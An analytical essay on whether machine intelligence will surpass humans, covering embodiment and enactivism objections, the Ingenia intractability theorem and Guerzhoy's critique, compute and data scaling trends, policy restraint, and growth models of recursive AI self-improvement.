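The psychologist James Gibson rejected the idea of information processing itself. According to his ecological psychology, the light reaching a moving animal already contains rich information about surfaces, distances and what the animal can do with them. The animal only has to pick this information up, and doesn't build an internal picture of the world from poor data and then reason about it.

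Catching a ball is a good example. A fielder might seem to need a calculation of the ball's path, but in 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman found a much simpler method. Suppose the ball lands after *T* seconds and travels horizontally at speed *v*, and ignore air resistance. After *t* seconds its height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is *v*(*T* − *t*). For a fielder standing at that point, the tangent of the angle at which the ball appears above the horizon is the height divided by the distance:

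tan(angle) = *gt* / 2*v*

This grows at a constant rate. If the fielder sees the rate increase, the ball will land behind them and they should run backwards. If the rate decreases, they should run forwards. A fielder who keeps the rate constant will arrive where the ball lands without predicting where that is.

The example supports Gibson's view that much of what looks like calculation in the head is a simple way of using what the body and the world provide. But it doesn't rule out information processing, since the fielder still has to detect how the angle is changing and adjust their running to it. An engineer could program a robot to do the same. Ecological psychology is therefore better evidence about which information brains process than about whether they process any.

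Enactivism goes further. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that a mind doesn't represent a ready-made world. A living thing brings forth a meaningful world by acting to keep itself alive, as when a bacterium swims towards sugar that matters to it only because of its metabolism. Campero and colleagues, writing about consciousness, found that "enactivism" covers several different objections to digital minds. Applied to intelligence, they have very different consequences:

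- **Coupling:** no computation can approximate the continuous interaction between an organism and its surroundings. A computer would then fail at some tasks that animals manage.
- **Analogue processing:** the mind depends on continuous processes that a digital machine can only emulate. A good enough emulation would still behave correctly.
- **Life:** only a living system, or one with the complexity of living tissue, can have a mind. A lifeless machine might do everything that a living one does and still lack a mind.

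Only the claim about coupling predicts that machines will fail at something, and robots are the natural way to test it. For decades, results in robotics seemed to support it. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving around.

Robots have since become good at several tasks that require them to adjust constantly and rapidly to the world. In 2023 a drone called Swift, which learned mostly in simulation, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In 2024 a table tennis robot from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never played, beating every beginner but losing to every advanced player. By then, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. The company Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its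 robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not seen in training, though they often made mistakes.

The best surviving form of the objection that intelligence needs a body concerns hands, which remain the hardest part to replicate. In a 2025 essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had long argued for the importance of a body to intelligence, predicted that humanoid robots would not become dexterous by watching videos of people. Human hands depend on thousands of touch sensors, and nobody has collected touch data on nearly the scale of text or video. But these are gaps in sensors and training data, and if engineers filled them, a digital computer could control the hand. Robots have also improved enough to rule out the broader claim that computation cannot cope at all with a continuous, changing world.

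The three-premise argument would also hold if robots never became good with their hands. A machine that was clumsy in a kitchen but far better than people at mathematics, engineering and strategy would have most of the abilities Harris had in mind.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

The remaining objection is mathematical, and it applies even if the mind is computational. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that a computer could think like a person in principle. But they argue that nobody can build one by training it on data, because the training problem is intractable: as situations become more complex, the resources needed grow too fast to be met in practice. For example, if a method takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would finish in about one second for *n* = 60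 but would need about 40,000 years for *n* = 100.

van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. She draws samples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

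Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B*ₛ*] ≥ |B*ₛ*| / |B| + ε(*n*)

- *s* is a situation that *n* binary digits can describe.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B*ₛ* is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*.
- |B*ₛ*| / |B| is the probability of picking a humanlike behaviour by chance.
- ε(*n*) is a small margin. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as 1/*n*².

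The standard is very low. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are humanlike, a program choosing at random would behave in a humanlike way 5% of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², Dr Ingenia's program has to do so only 5.01% of the time. She doesn't even have to succeed in producing such a program every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible. According to van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia Theorem, no method can reliably do even this in a feasible amount of time.

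They prove it by contradiction, using another problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples of inputs paired with a 0 or a 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every answer correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to decide which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, given a standard conjecture that most experts believe but nobody has proved. If a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed, it would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

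1. Run the learning method on the samples to get a program.
2. Test the program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If it clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none does.

No fast method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so none can solve AI-by-Learning either. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look humanlike in casual tests but go wrong in exponentially many situations.

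### Which distribution the proof is about

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem, but can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly in the proof. This is because the learning method has to work on whatever samples the Perfect-vs-Chance problem provides. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution. Computer scientists already knew that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples, and cryptographers rely on this when they design codes.

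Human behaviour has structure that an arbitrary distribution need not have. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learning method can fail on scrambled codes and still succeed on data with this much structure, just as a forecaster can do well in a world where weather persists even though no forecaster does well on average over all possible worlds. Guerzhoy shows that if the proof ignored this structure, it would also rule out learning that machines already do. Every step still applies if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, yet neural networks have been learning to label those photographs since 2012. The same steps would even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

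A defender might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people with pen and paper can carry out very complicated algorithms, including secret codes, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy accepts that no learner could predict messages encrypted with a secret key, but another person couldn't predict them either, so this failure is not interesting. Learning a calculation might also become much easier if the data included its intermediate steps. A successful repair would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that no learning method happens to suit it. Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem leaves open whether human-level AI is possible.

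Children are another difficulty for the broader reading of the theorem. Dr Ingenia may use any method, and a child's brain is a physical system that comes to behave like a human within a few years. The brain inherits much of what it needs, but the theorem allows a method to start with useful structure. Evolution also had to produce the inherited structure. Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then either human existence is an exponentially unlikely accident or the conjecture behind the theorem is false.

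Language models also provide fairly direct evidence. A person's next words are a behaviour, and the text so far is a large part of the situation. Models predict the next fragment of new human writing far better than chance, which is all Dr Ingenia had to do. The theorem concerns how difficulty grows with the length of the situation, so success at one length would not refute it. But the amount of text a model can take into account grew from about 500 fragments in 2018 to a million in some models by 2024, and a longer context generally improves the predictions.

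The theorem's standard of success is also wrong for the three-premise argument. Van Rooij and colleagues ask whether a machine can behave like a person. A chess program that beats every grandmaster could fail a test of humanlike chess because it plays moves no person would consider. If they were right that AI systems will always be poor copies of human minds, cognitive scientists would have good reason not to use them as models of people, but machines could still surpass people by thinking differently.

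### If the brain is not a computer

Penrose and Dreyfus both treat the brain as a physical mechanism, though they deny that it is an ordinary computer. Chalmers's reply to such critics, that engineers could copy the mechanism, therefore applies to both. If insight depends on special quantum processes, engineers could build devices that use them. If skill depends on something below the level of rules and symbols, they could copy that too, and neural networks may already be a step towards it. Searle reached the same conclusion about understanding, allowing that an artificial machine with the brain's causal powers could think. Even Bishop and Nasuto, who tie consciousness to metabolism, leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness.

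This reply weakens the second premise, because the case for continued progress rests mostly on digital computers, with their faster chips, better algorithms and larger training runs. If high intelligence needed quantum devices or artificial living tissue, none of this progress would produce it, and people would have to develop a technology that barely exists. The conclusion might still be true, but there would be much less reason to expect it soon. The plausibility of this scenario depends on what ordinary computers still cannot do, and that list has become much shorter since Lucas, Dreyfus and Searle wrote.

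## Whether AI systems will keep being improved

The second premise is that people can keep improving AI systems and will want to. Harris put both claims in one sentence, "So we will do this, if we can", and argued mainly that people will want to. Most of the evidence since then is about whether they can.

### The two doors

Harris uses two doors to argue that there are only two possible futures, one in which progress in AI stops permanently and one in which machines overtake people. A financial crash, a war or a ten-year ban would not count as a permanent stop, because engineers could start again afterwards and his argument doesn't depend on when machines overtake people.

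But engineers might go on improving their machines for ever by amounts too small to matter, or a healthy civilisation might decide to stop. Harris dismissed each possibility in a phrase, the first with "any progress is enough" and the second with "there's no brake to pull".

### Extendible methods

Chalmers defends the engineering claim with the idea of an extendible method, a way of building intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. His argument has three steps:

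1. If people build human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method.
2. If the method is extendible, they will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will produce an AI more intelligent than any human.

Chalmers thinks the last two steps follow from the definition, so only the first needs defending. But the third step needs slightly more than the definition. People must be able to extend the method repeatedly, because his human-level AI only has to match an average person, and one improvement might not make it smarter than the smartest person.

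Some ways of producing intelligence can't obviously be improved to produce more of it. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers points out, getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem, but he expects it to help indirectly, because researchers could modify emulated brains or learn from them how thinking works. Machine learning looks much more promising, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. A LessWrong wiki entry adds advantages that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed for software in general. Engineers can copy a program, edit it and give it more computing power, none of which they can easily do to a brain.

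Neural networks have so far supported Chalmers's view. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and the models have kept getting better. But a method that has been extendible for many steps may not remain so. The word "easily" in the definition also leaves out the cost, which has risen enormously.

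### Whether any progress is enough

Chalmers gives an example of how intelligence could keep increasing without ever passing a fixed limit. Suppose the first generation of improvement raises intelligence by 10%, and each later generation adds half the percentage of the one before. Starting from 100, machine intelligence would rise to 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 and 120.6. Every generation would be more intelligent than the last, but none would pass 121.4. If the most intelligent human scores 150 on the same scale, the machines would never reach that level.

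AI systems could improve without limit even if each gain were smaller than the last. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), there is no ceiling, but it takes about 620 generations to double the starting level and about six billion to multiply it by ten. Harris's remark that the rate of progress doesn't matter is true of this series, but the result would take longer than a human lifetime to arrive.

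Even though progress continues, whether machines will surpass people depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which we have to measure.

### How fast effective compute is growing

The usual measure of the inputs to AI progress is effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, developers invest about 2.5 times as much money, and better algorithms make each unit of compute about 3 times as effective. Together, these factors multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. If this rate lasted for ten years, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold.

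**Hardware.** The first factor, chip performance per dollar, is the steadiest and has a record going back six decades. Analysts calculate it by dividing a chip's speed by its price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses each chip's theoretical peak speed and leaves out the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings. It also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, although AI training typically uses less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. Nearly all of that gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips, so a single year's figure can be misleading.

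**Investment.** Multiplying the first two factors gives growth of 3.75 times a year in the compute developers can buy, close to the fourfold growth that Genewein and colleagues cite for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's figures are higher but also consistent with each other. The cost of training frontier language models has risen 3.5-fold a year, which multiplied by 1.49 gives about 5.2, and the compute used to train them has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

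The supply of chips has grown more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains that Epoch works from financial reports and analysts' estimates, and converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 processors.

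Unlike the 2.5 for investment, this 2.5 already includes the improvement in chips, so multiplying it by another 1.5 would count that improvement twice. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the industry's effective compute would grow about 7.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. Leading companies can increase their compute faster for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, when the world's stock tripled. But if the largest training runs grew fivefold a year and the supply only 2.5-fold, their share of the supply would double every year. A share of 1% would become 64% in six years, so growth in training compute must eventually slow to the pace of chip production.

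**Algorithms.** The third factor is the hardest to measure. Researchers either track how the minimum compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time, or estimate how much extra compute improves a model and credit any further improvement to algorithms. Suppose the best models gain 5 points in a year with no increase in compute. If ten times the compute normally adds 10 points, the year's new algorithms helped as much as using about 3.2 times the compute. If it adds only 5 points, they helped as much as using 10 times the compute. A small error in estimating the effect of compute therefore causes a large error in estimating the effect of algorithms.

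*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this approach with Meta's LLaMA models and put the gain at 5 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 10. The effect on the total is large:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7.5× | 560 million times |
| 3× | 11.25× | 32 billion times |
| 5× | 18.75× | 5.4 trillion times |
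| 10× | 37.5× | 5,500 trillion times |

Multiplying the three factors also assumes that they are independent, which they probably aren't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small network one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. These innovations, together with others that other researchers had measured, could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

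Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that help larger networks more. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It needed about an eighth of the compute its predecessor needed to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the transformer and a better rule for balancing network size against training data accounted for 88% of the gain they could explain, counted in doublings. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest transformer had only 29 million weights. But if it is right, a stall in investment would slow algorithmic progress too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an estimate with the same pattern, in which training algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

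Some of this growth makes AI cheaper without making it cleverer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, because of competition and better chips and algorithms. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if investment stopped growing, a task that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. That would transform the economy, but a machine that does the same work for less money is no closer to superintelligence unless many such machines can together do what one cannot.

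Nobody knows how effective compute translates into intelligence at higher levels. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since late 2024, while the compute behind them grew exponentially. We can't tell from this trend whether returns are diminishing, because a point on the index isn't a natural unit. As Chalmers observed about measures of intelligence in general, a different scale could turn the same straight line into an exponential curve.

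### Research gets harder

These trends depend on people continuing to find improvements, and improvements tend to become harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year. The factor depends on which companies' spending is counted, and is 8 on the most conservative measure and 352 if only Intel and AMD are included. They found the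 same pattern in crop yields, medicine and the American economy as a whole, where research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

Bloom and colleagues measure how hard it is to sustain *exponential* growth, so their findings are less discouraging than they sound. Suppose that ideas become harder to find as chips improve, at the rate their figures imply, and that the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level. In a simple model, transistor counts would still have grown about 1,100-fold by 2014, compared with actual growth of roughly three-million-fold. Progress would have slowed greatly, but it would not have approached a ceiling as in Chalmers's example.

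AI research may have the same problem in a worse form. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) reports that each breakthrough since 2012 made room for more new ideas, but that researchers used them up faster than they had after the previous breakthrough. One likely reason is that when thousands of researchers work on the same approach, many of them explore the same directions.

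So far, AI companies have compensated for declining research productivity by hiring. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. This can't last, since a company with 1,000 employees that grew 2.5-fold a year would have more than nine million after ten years. The alternative is for AI systems to do the research. Genewein and colleagues point out that at their estimated rate of progress, the same money would run 18 times as many artificial researchers after a little over a year. Declining productivity is a minor obstacle if AI can replace human researchers, but if it can't, progress will probably slow when the hiring boom ends.

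### The supply of training data

Developers also need more text as they use more compute. They use extra compute most efficiently by increasing network size and training data in equal proportion. Because compute depends on the product of the two, 100 times the compute requires 10 times the data. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers need about 2.2 times as much data each year, or 125 times as much after six years. People don't write nearly that fast, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

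Models can produce unlimited text, but training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output tends to make it worse. Such training works better if something improves or checks the output first. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without studying any human games. It searched ahead from each position to find better moves than its network would have chosen without searching, then trained the network to choose those moves directly. A language model can similarly spend a long time on a problem, and developers can train the next model on its best answers. They can also let models learn by trial and error in simulated environments, and this kind of training has begun to match or overtake learning from text as the largest use of compute in developing a model.

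These methods use compute to produce data, so the shortage of text need not end progress. They work best where a computer can check the result, as it can with a chess game, a proof or a program that has to pass tests. Nobody has an equally reliable check for a historical argument or a business strategy. A shortage of good data could therefore leave machines far ahead of people in some subjects and level with them in others.

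### Money and energy

Investment is the factor with the most visible limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, and estimates that it is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, spending of $40 billion a year would rise to $2.6 trillion a year after three years and $10 trillion after four, about a third of annual US economic output.

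Electricity is a related constraint. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. The largest sites now approach a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. At that rate, the record would reach about 16 gigawatts in a little over three years. Moving data between thousands of chips can also become the slowest part of the work, and then doubling the number of chips less than doubles the speed.

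Revenue is the main factor favoring continued improvement. If AI systems do enough valuable work, the revenue can fund their successors, and companies have a reason to keep building as long as each expansion earns back its cost. Efficiency gains also help. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI expects a compute shortage soon if current trends continue, with higher prices for the most capable models, but it thinks the main trends in training look set to continue until 2030.

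Growth in spending must eventually slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy. That would reduce the spending factor in Genewein and colleagues' calculation from 2.5 to little more than 1, leaving at most about 4.5-fold growth a year, or less if algorithms depend on scale. The present rate of progress is therefore temporary unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. This matters more for forecasts of when superintelligence might arrive than for Harris's conclusion, which fails only if progress levels off too low.

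### The limits of current neural networks

Progress could level off because the current method is inadequate. Developers now train a large network on human data, tune it and then freeze its weights. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this method will not reach human-level AI without additions. The missing abilities include learning continuously from experience and making reliable decisions over long periods. Some faults may be deeper. For example, a network that learns to act by predicting records of people's actions can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the world.

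Developers have so far dealt with such limits by extending their existing methods instead of replacing them. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On Epoch AI's index, the best models have since improved by 14 points a year, more than twice the 6 points a year for models without this ability, although many people had expected progress to slow.

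McDermott objected to relying on breakthroughs because one success doesn't guarantee another. If the next obstacle requires an entirely new kind of system, past trends are a poor guide to how long the search will take. But a long search would only delay machine minds beyond human cognition. To rule them out, a critic has to argue that no method humans could find would overcome the obstacle, and the failure of one design is weak evidence for that.

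### Deliberate restraint

Even if engineers can keep improving AI systems, people might choose not to. Chalmers considers disinclination and active prevention more likely to stop progress than disasters or shortages. People do sometimes give up valuable technologies. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and three decades later nobody is known to have cloned a person, largely because governments and scientists oppose it. This counts against Harris's view that the value of intelligence makes restraint impossible.

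Competition makes AI development harder to stop. When Chalmers discussed AI with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the US government would not prevent the research, because a foreign power might then succeed first. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that, historically, states that adopted powerful technologies tended to outlast those that refused them.

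Many people still want restraint. Genewein and colleagues cite research showing strong public support for regulating AI, even when the question describes regulation as slowing the benefits. Some AI researchers and policymakers want to cap the pace of progress, while others object that a cap would delay advances in medicine and climate science. Some companies accept in their safety policies that slowing down is a legitimate response when there is too little evidence that a system is safe. In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading companies carried on.

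Governments have so far regulated AI without trying to halt it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties, such as evaluating risks and reporting serious incidents, on developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training compute. Genewein and colleagues think common international rules are hard to achieve and perhaps unrealistic, because a country that slows down alone may lose ground economically and militarily. They add that a large, visible accident could make further scaling politically infeasible. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Frontier AI depends on such chips, so governments can slow its development by controlling them, though the United States has so far used this power to slow a rival.

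To halt AI progress for long, governments would have to keep tightening their limits on training. Suppose they all agreed to cap the compute used in any training run. If algorithms improved threefold a year, then after two years a developer could achieve under the cap what would have taken nine times as much compute at the start. To hold capabilities constant, governments would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year. Smaller cuts would be enough if algorithmic progress depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, because the cap would then slow that progress too. At the small-scale rate of 1.5-fold a year, governments would have to lower the cap by a third each year.

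Restraint can therefore delay improvement, possibly for a long time, but a temporary pause doesn't refute the second premise. Chalmers doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. It would have to hold in every country with enough chips to improve AI systems, and outlast each government that agreed to it.

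## How AI could improve its own successors

AI companies cannot keep multiplying their staff, so rapid progress may soon depend on AI systems doing more of the research. These systems might only replace the researchers that companies can't hire, or they might start Good's intelligence explosion. The three-premise argument doesn't depend on an explosion, but one would make progress much less likely to stall near the human level.

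### Four kinds of self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" for at least four processes:

- **Refining an answer:** a model writes a program, finds a mistake in it and corrects it. The program gets better but the model stays the same.
- **Keeping a change:** the system saves a debugging tool it has written, edits its own harness or updates its weights, so it also does better on later tasks.
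- **AI research automation:** AI systems do the work of developing AI, for example by finding a cheaper way to train the next model.
- **Recursive self-improvement:** the next model is better at finding such methods, which makes the improvement after that easier.

Only the last of these is recursive. A company could have machines do all its research without starting a recursive process if each successor were no better at research than the one before, or if ideas became scarce faster than the machines became better at finding them.

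Writers often blur these differences. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that some people apply "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback from models to better models, while others reserve it for fully autonomous development or for growth faster than exponential. METR therefore avoids the term in technical work. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study bounded refinement, where a system improves against a fixed external standard. Even this can achieve less than it seems to. In one experiment they describe, nine language models revised their own literary translations, and style and fluency improved more, and more consistently, than faithfulness to the original.

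### Gödel machines

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, an ideal form of recursive self-improvement. It is a program that contains a full description of itself, its hardware and its goal. One part works on the goal while another searches for proofs about the program. If the search finds a proof that replacing some of the code now would serve the goal better than continuing to search, the program makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, so one improvement can make the next easier to find.

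The demand for proof makes the design impractical. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) shows that no general procedure can decide whether a change improves a program. A Gödel machine would therefore pass over useful changes that it couldn't prove useful. Engineers who have used the name for working systems judge changes by test results instead of proofs. These systems lack Schmidhuber's guarantee, since a change that raises a test score may do harm elsewhere.

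### Chalmers's induction

Chalmers argues by induction for the step from AI+ to AI++, reasoning from each machine in a series to the next. If every machine creates another that is more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed ratio, the series eventually reaches AI++. The argument doesn't require a proof of each improvement, and it has the same form as his argument about the capacity G.

Good's reasoning shows only that each machine can build a better one, and the improvements could shrink each time. Intelligence could then level off, as in Chalmers's example of gains that halve with every generation. Chalmers rules this out by assuming the proportionality thesis, that design ability always rises in proportion to intelligence. If it is true, and people with an intelligence of 100 can build a machine with 110, that machine can build one with 121. The argument would still work if the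 thesis held for only one type of system and one size of step, and failed after a hundred generations, because the machines would already be superintelligent by then. The series could also start with a system less intelligent than humans, if it could improve itself.

Chalmers offers thin evidence. He points out that Turing could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing of importance. But Turing built on other people's mathematics, and one inventor's success is little evidence of how the gains might shrink after ten generations of AI. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He adds that a limited gain in intelligence could still have some of the effects of an explosion if the machines also became much faster.

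### A growth model of the feedback loop

It is hard to test the proportionality thesis without an agreed measure of intelligence. Economists get round this by modelling the efficiency of AI software instead. Let *A* be the amount of AI work that developers can get out of a fixed stock of chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a standard theory of how research drives growth, which amounts to this:

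growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*^λ / *A*^β

- *E* is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. It is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how quickly research gets harder. If β = 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate each time *A* doubles.
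- *k* is a constant.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Each time *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Replacing *E* with *A*, and letting *k* absorb the constant of proportion, gives:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(λ − β)

Each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that β = 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

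| λ | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 | 30 years |
| 1 | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 5.8 years |

When λ is 0.7, software improves forever, but more and more slowly. When λ is 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 93 months. Ord assumes that λ can't exceed 1, so 1.2 is only an illustration. But the doubling times depend on the difference between λ and β, so λ = 0.8 with β = 0.6 would give the same results as λ = 1.2.

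In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a more extreme case. He supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that the researchers are programs running on the faster computers. Successive doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. In the model, this case has λ = 1 and β = 0, so research never gets harder.

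Ord points out that the model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence: it produces more and more artificial researchers, who need not be any cleverer than the first. He thinks the model may still be a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimating the threshold

Progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, so researchers try to estimate λ/β, the return to research effort. If software improves at a steady rate, this ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

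Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of this ratio from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster within about a year and a half. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the effort behind it has grown. However, it measures effort by the number of human researchers, and their experiments have also used rapidly growing amounts of compute, so some of the progress attributed to researchers could have come from the added compute.

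*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts compute as part of research effort and puts the ratio of growth in software efficiency to growth in effort at about 1, since efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. It also estimates that today, when AI does only part of the research, progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that its models, after gaining 16 points, made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, and engineers probably overestimate their own gains.

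So the loop appears too weak at present. But the 15% threshold holds only if the ratio is 1. At a ratio of 1.2, the threshold would be about 13%, and at 1.9 it would be about 8%, which the reported gains already exceed. The gain per point also seems to be rising as models take on more of the work.

### The recursive reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the threshold as a recursive reproduction number, which resembles the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

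*R* = χ*a* / σ

- *a* is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research.
- χ is the share of this gain that survives testing, review and the training of the next system.
- σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress.

Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 3% but would make further progress 2% harder. If half the gain survives, *R* is 0.75 and the effect fades from one development cycle to the next. If four-fifths survives, *R* is 1.2 and the effect grows. In the growth model above, *R* equals λ/β.

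Fast progress doesn't show that *R* is above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff and chips speed up progress without changing *R*, because they bring discoveries sooner but also use up ideas sooner. *R* can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and it can fall below 1 again as researchers use up the ideas in one approach.

Companies that learn from each other can cross the threshold of *R* = 1 together even if none could alone. Suppose each of two companies carries 0.7 of an improvement into its own next cycle and passes 0.4 to the other. Each company's own *R* is only 0.7, but if both start with an improvement of the same size, each gains 1.1 times that much in the next cycle.

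In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to whole fields of research. Discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more research in all of them. Their simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI, reached infinite growth within six years with software research fully automated and only 5% automation elsewhere.

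### Why growth would not become infinite

Few if any people who use these models expect an infinite quantity of anything, so the 93-month limit is better understood as a date by which the model must have stopped describing the world. Ord argues that the model would probably fail earlier because of the generation time, the time one round of the loop takes. The equation assumes that every improvement helps the next immediately, but developers first have to build and test a new system. If this always takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so *A* stays finite however large the gains become.

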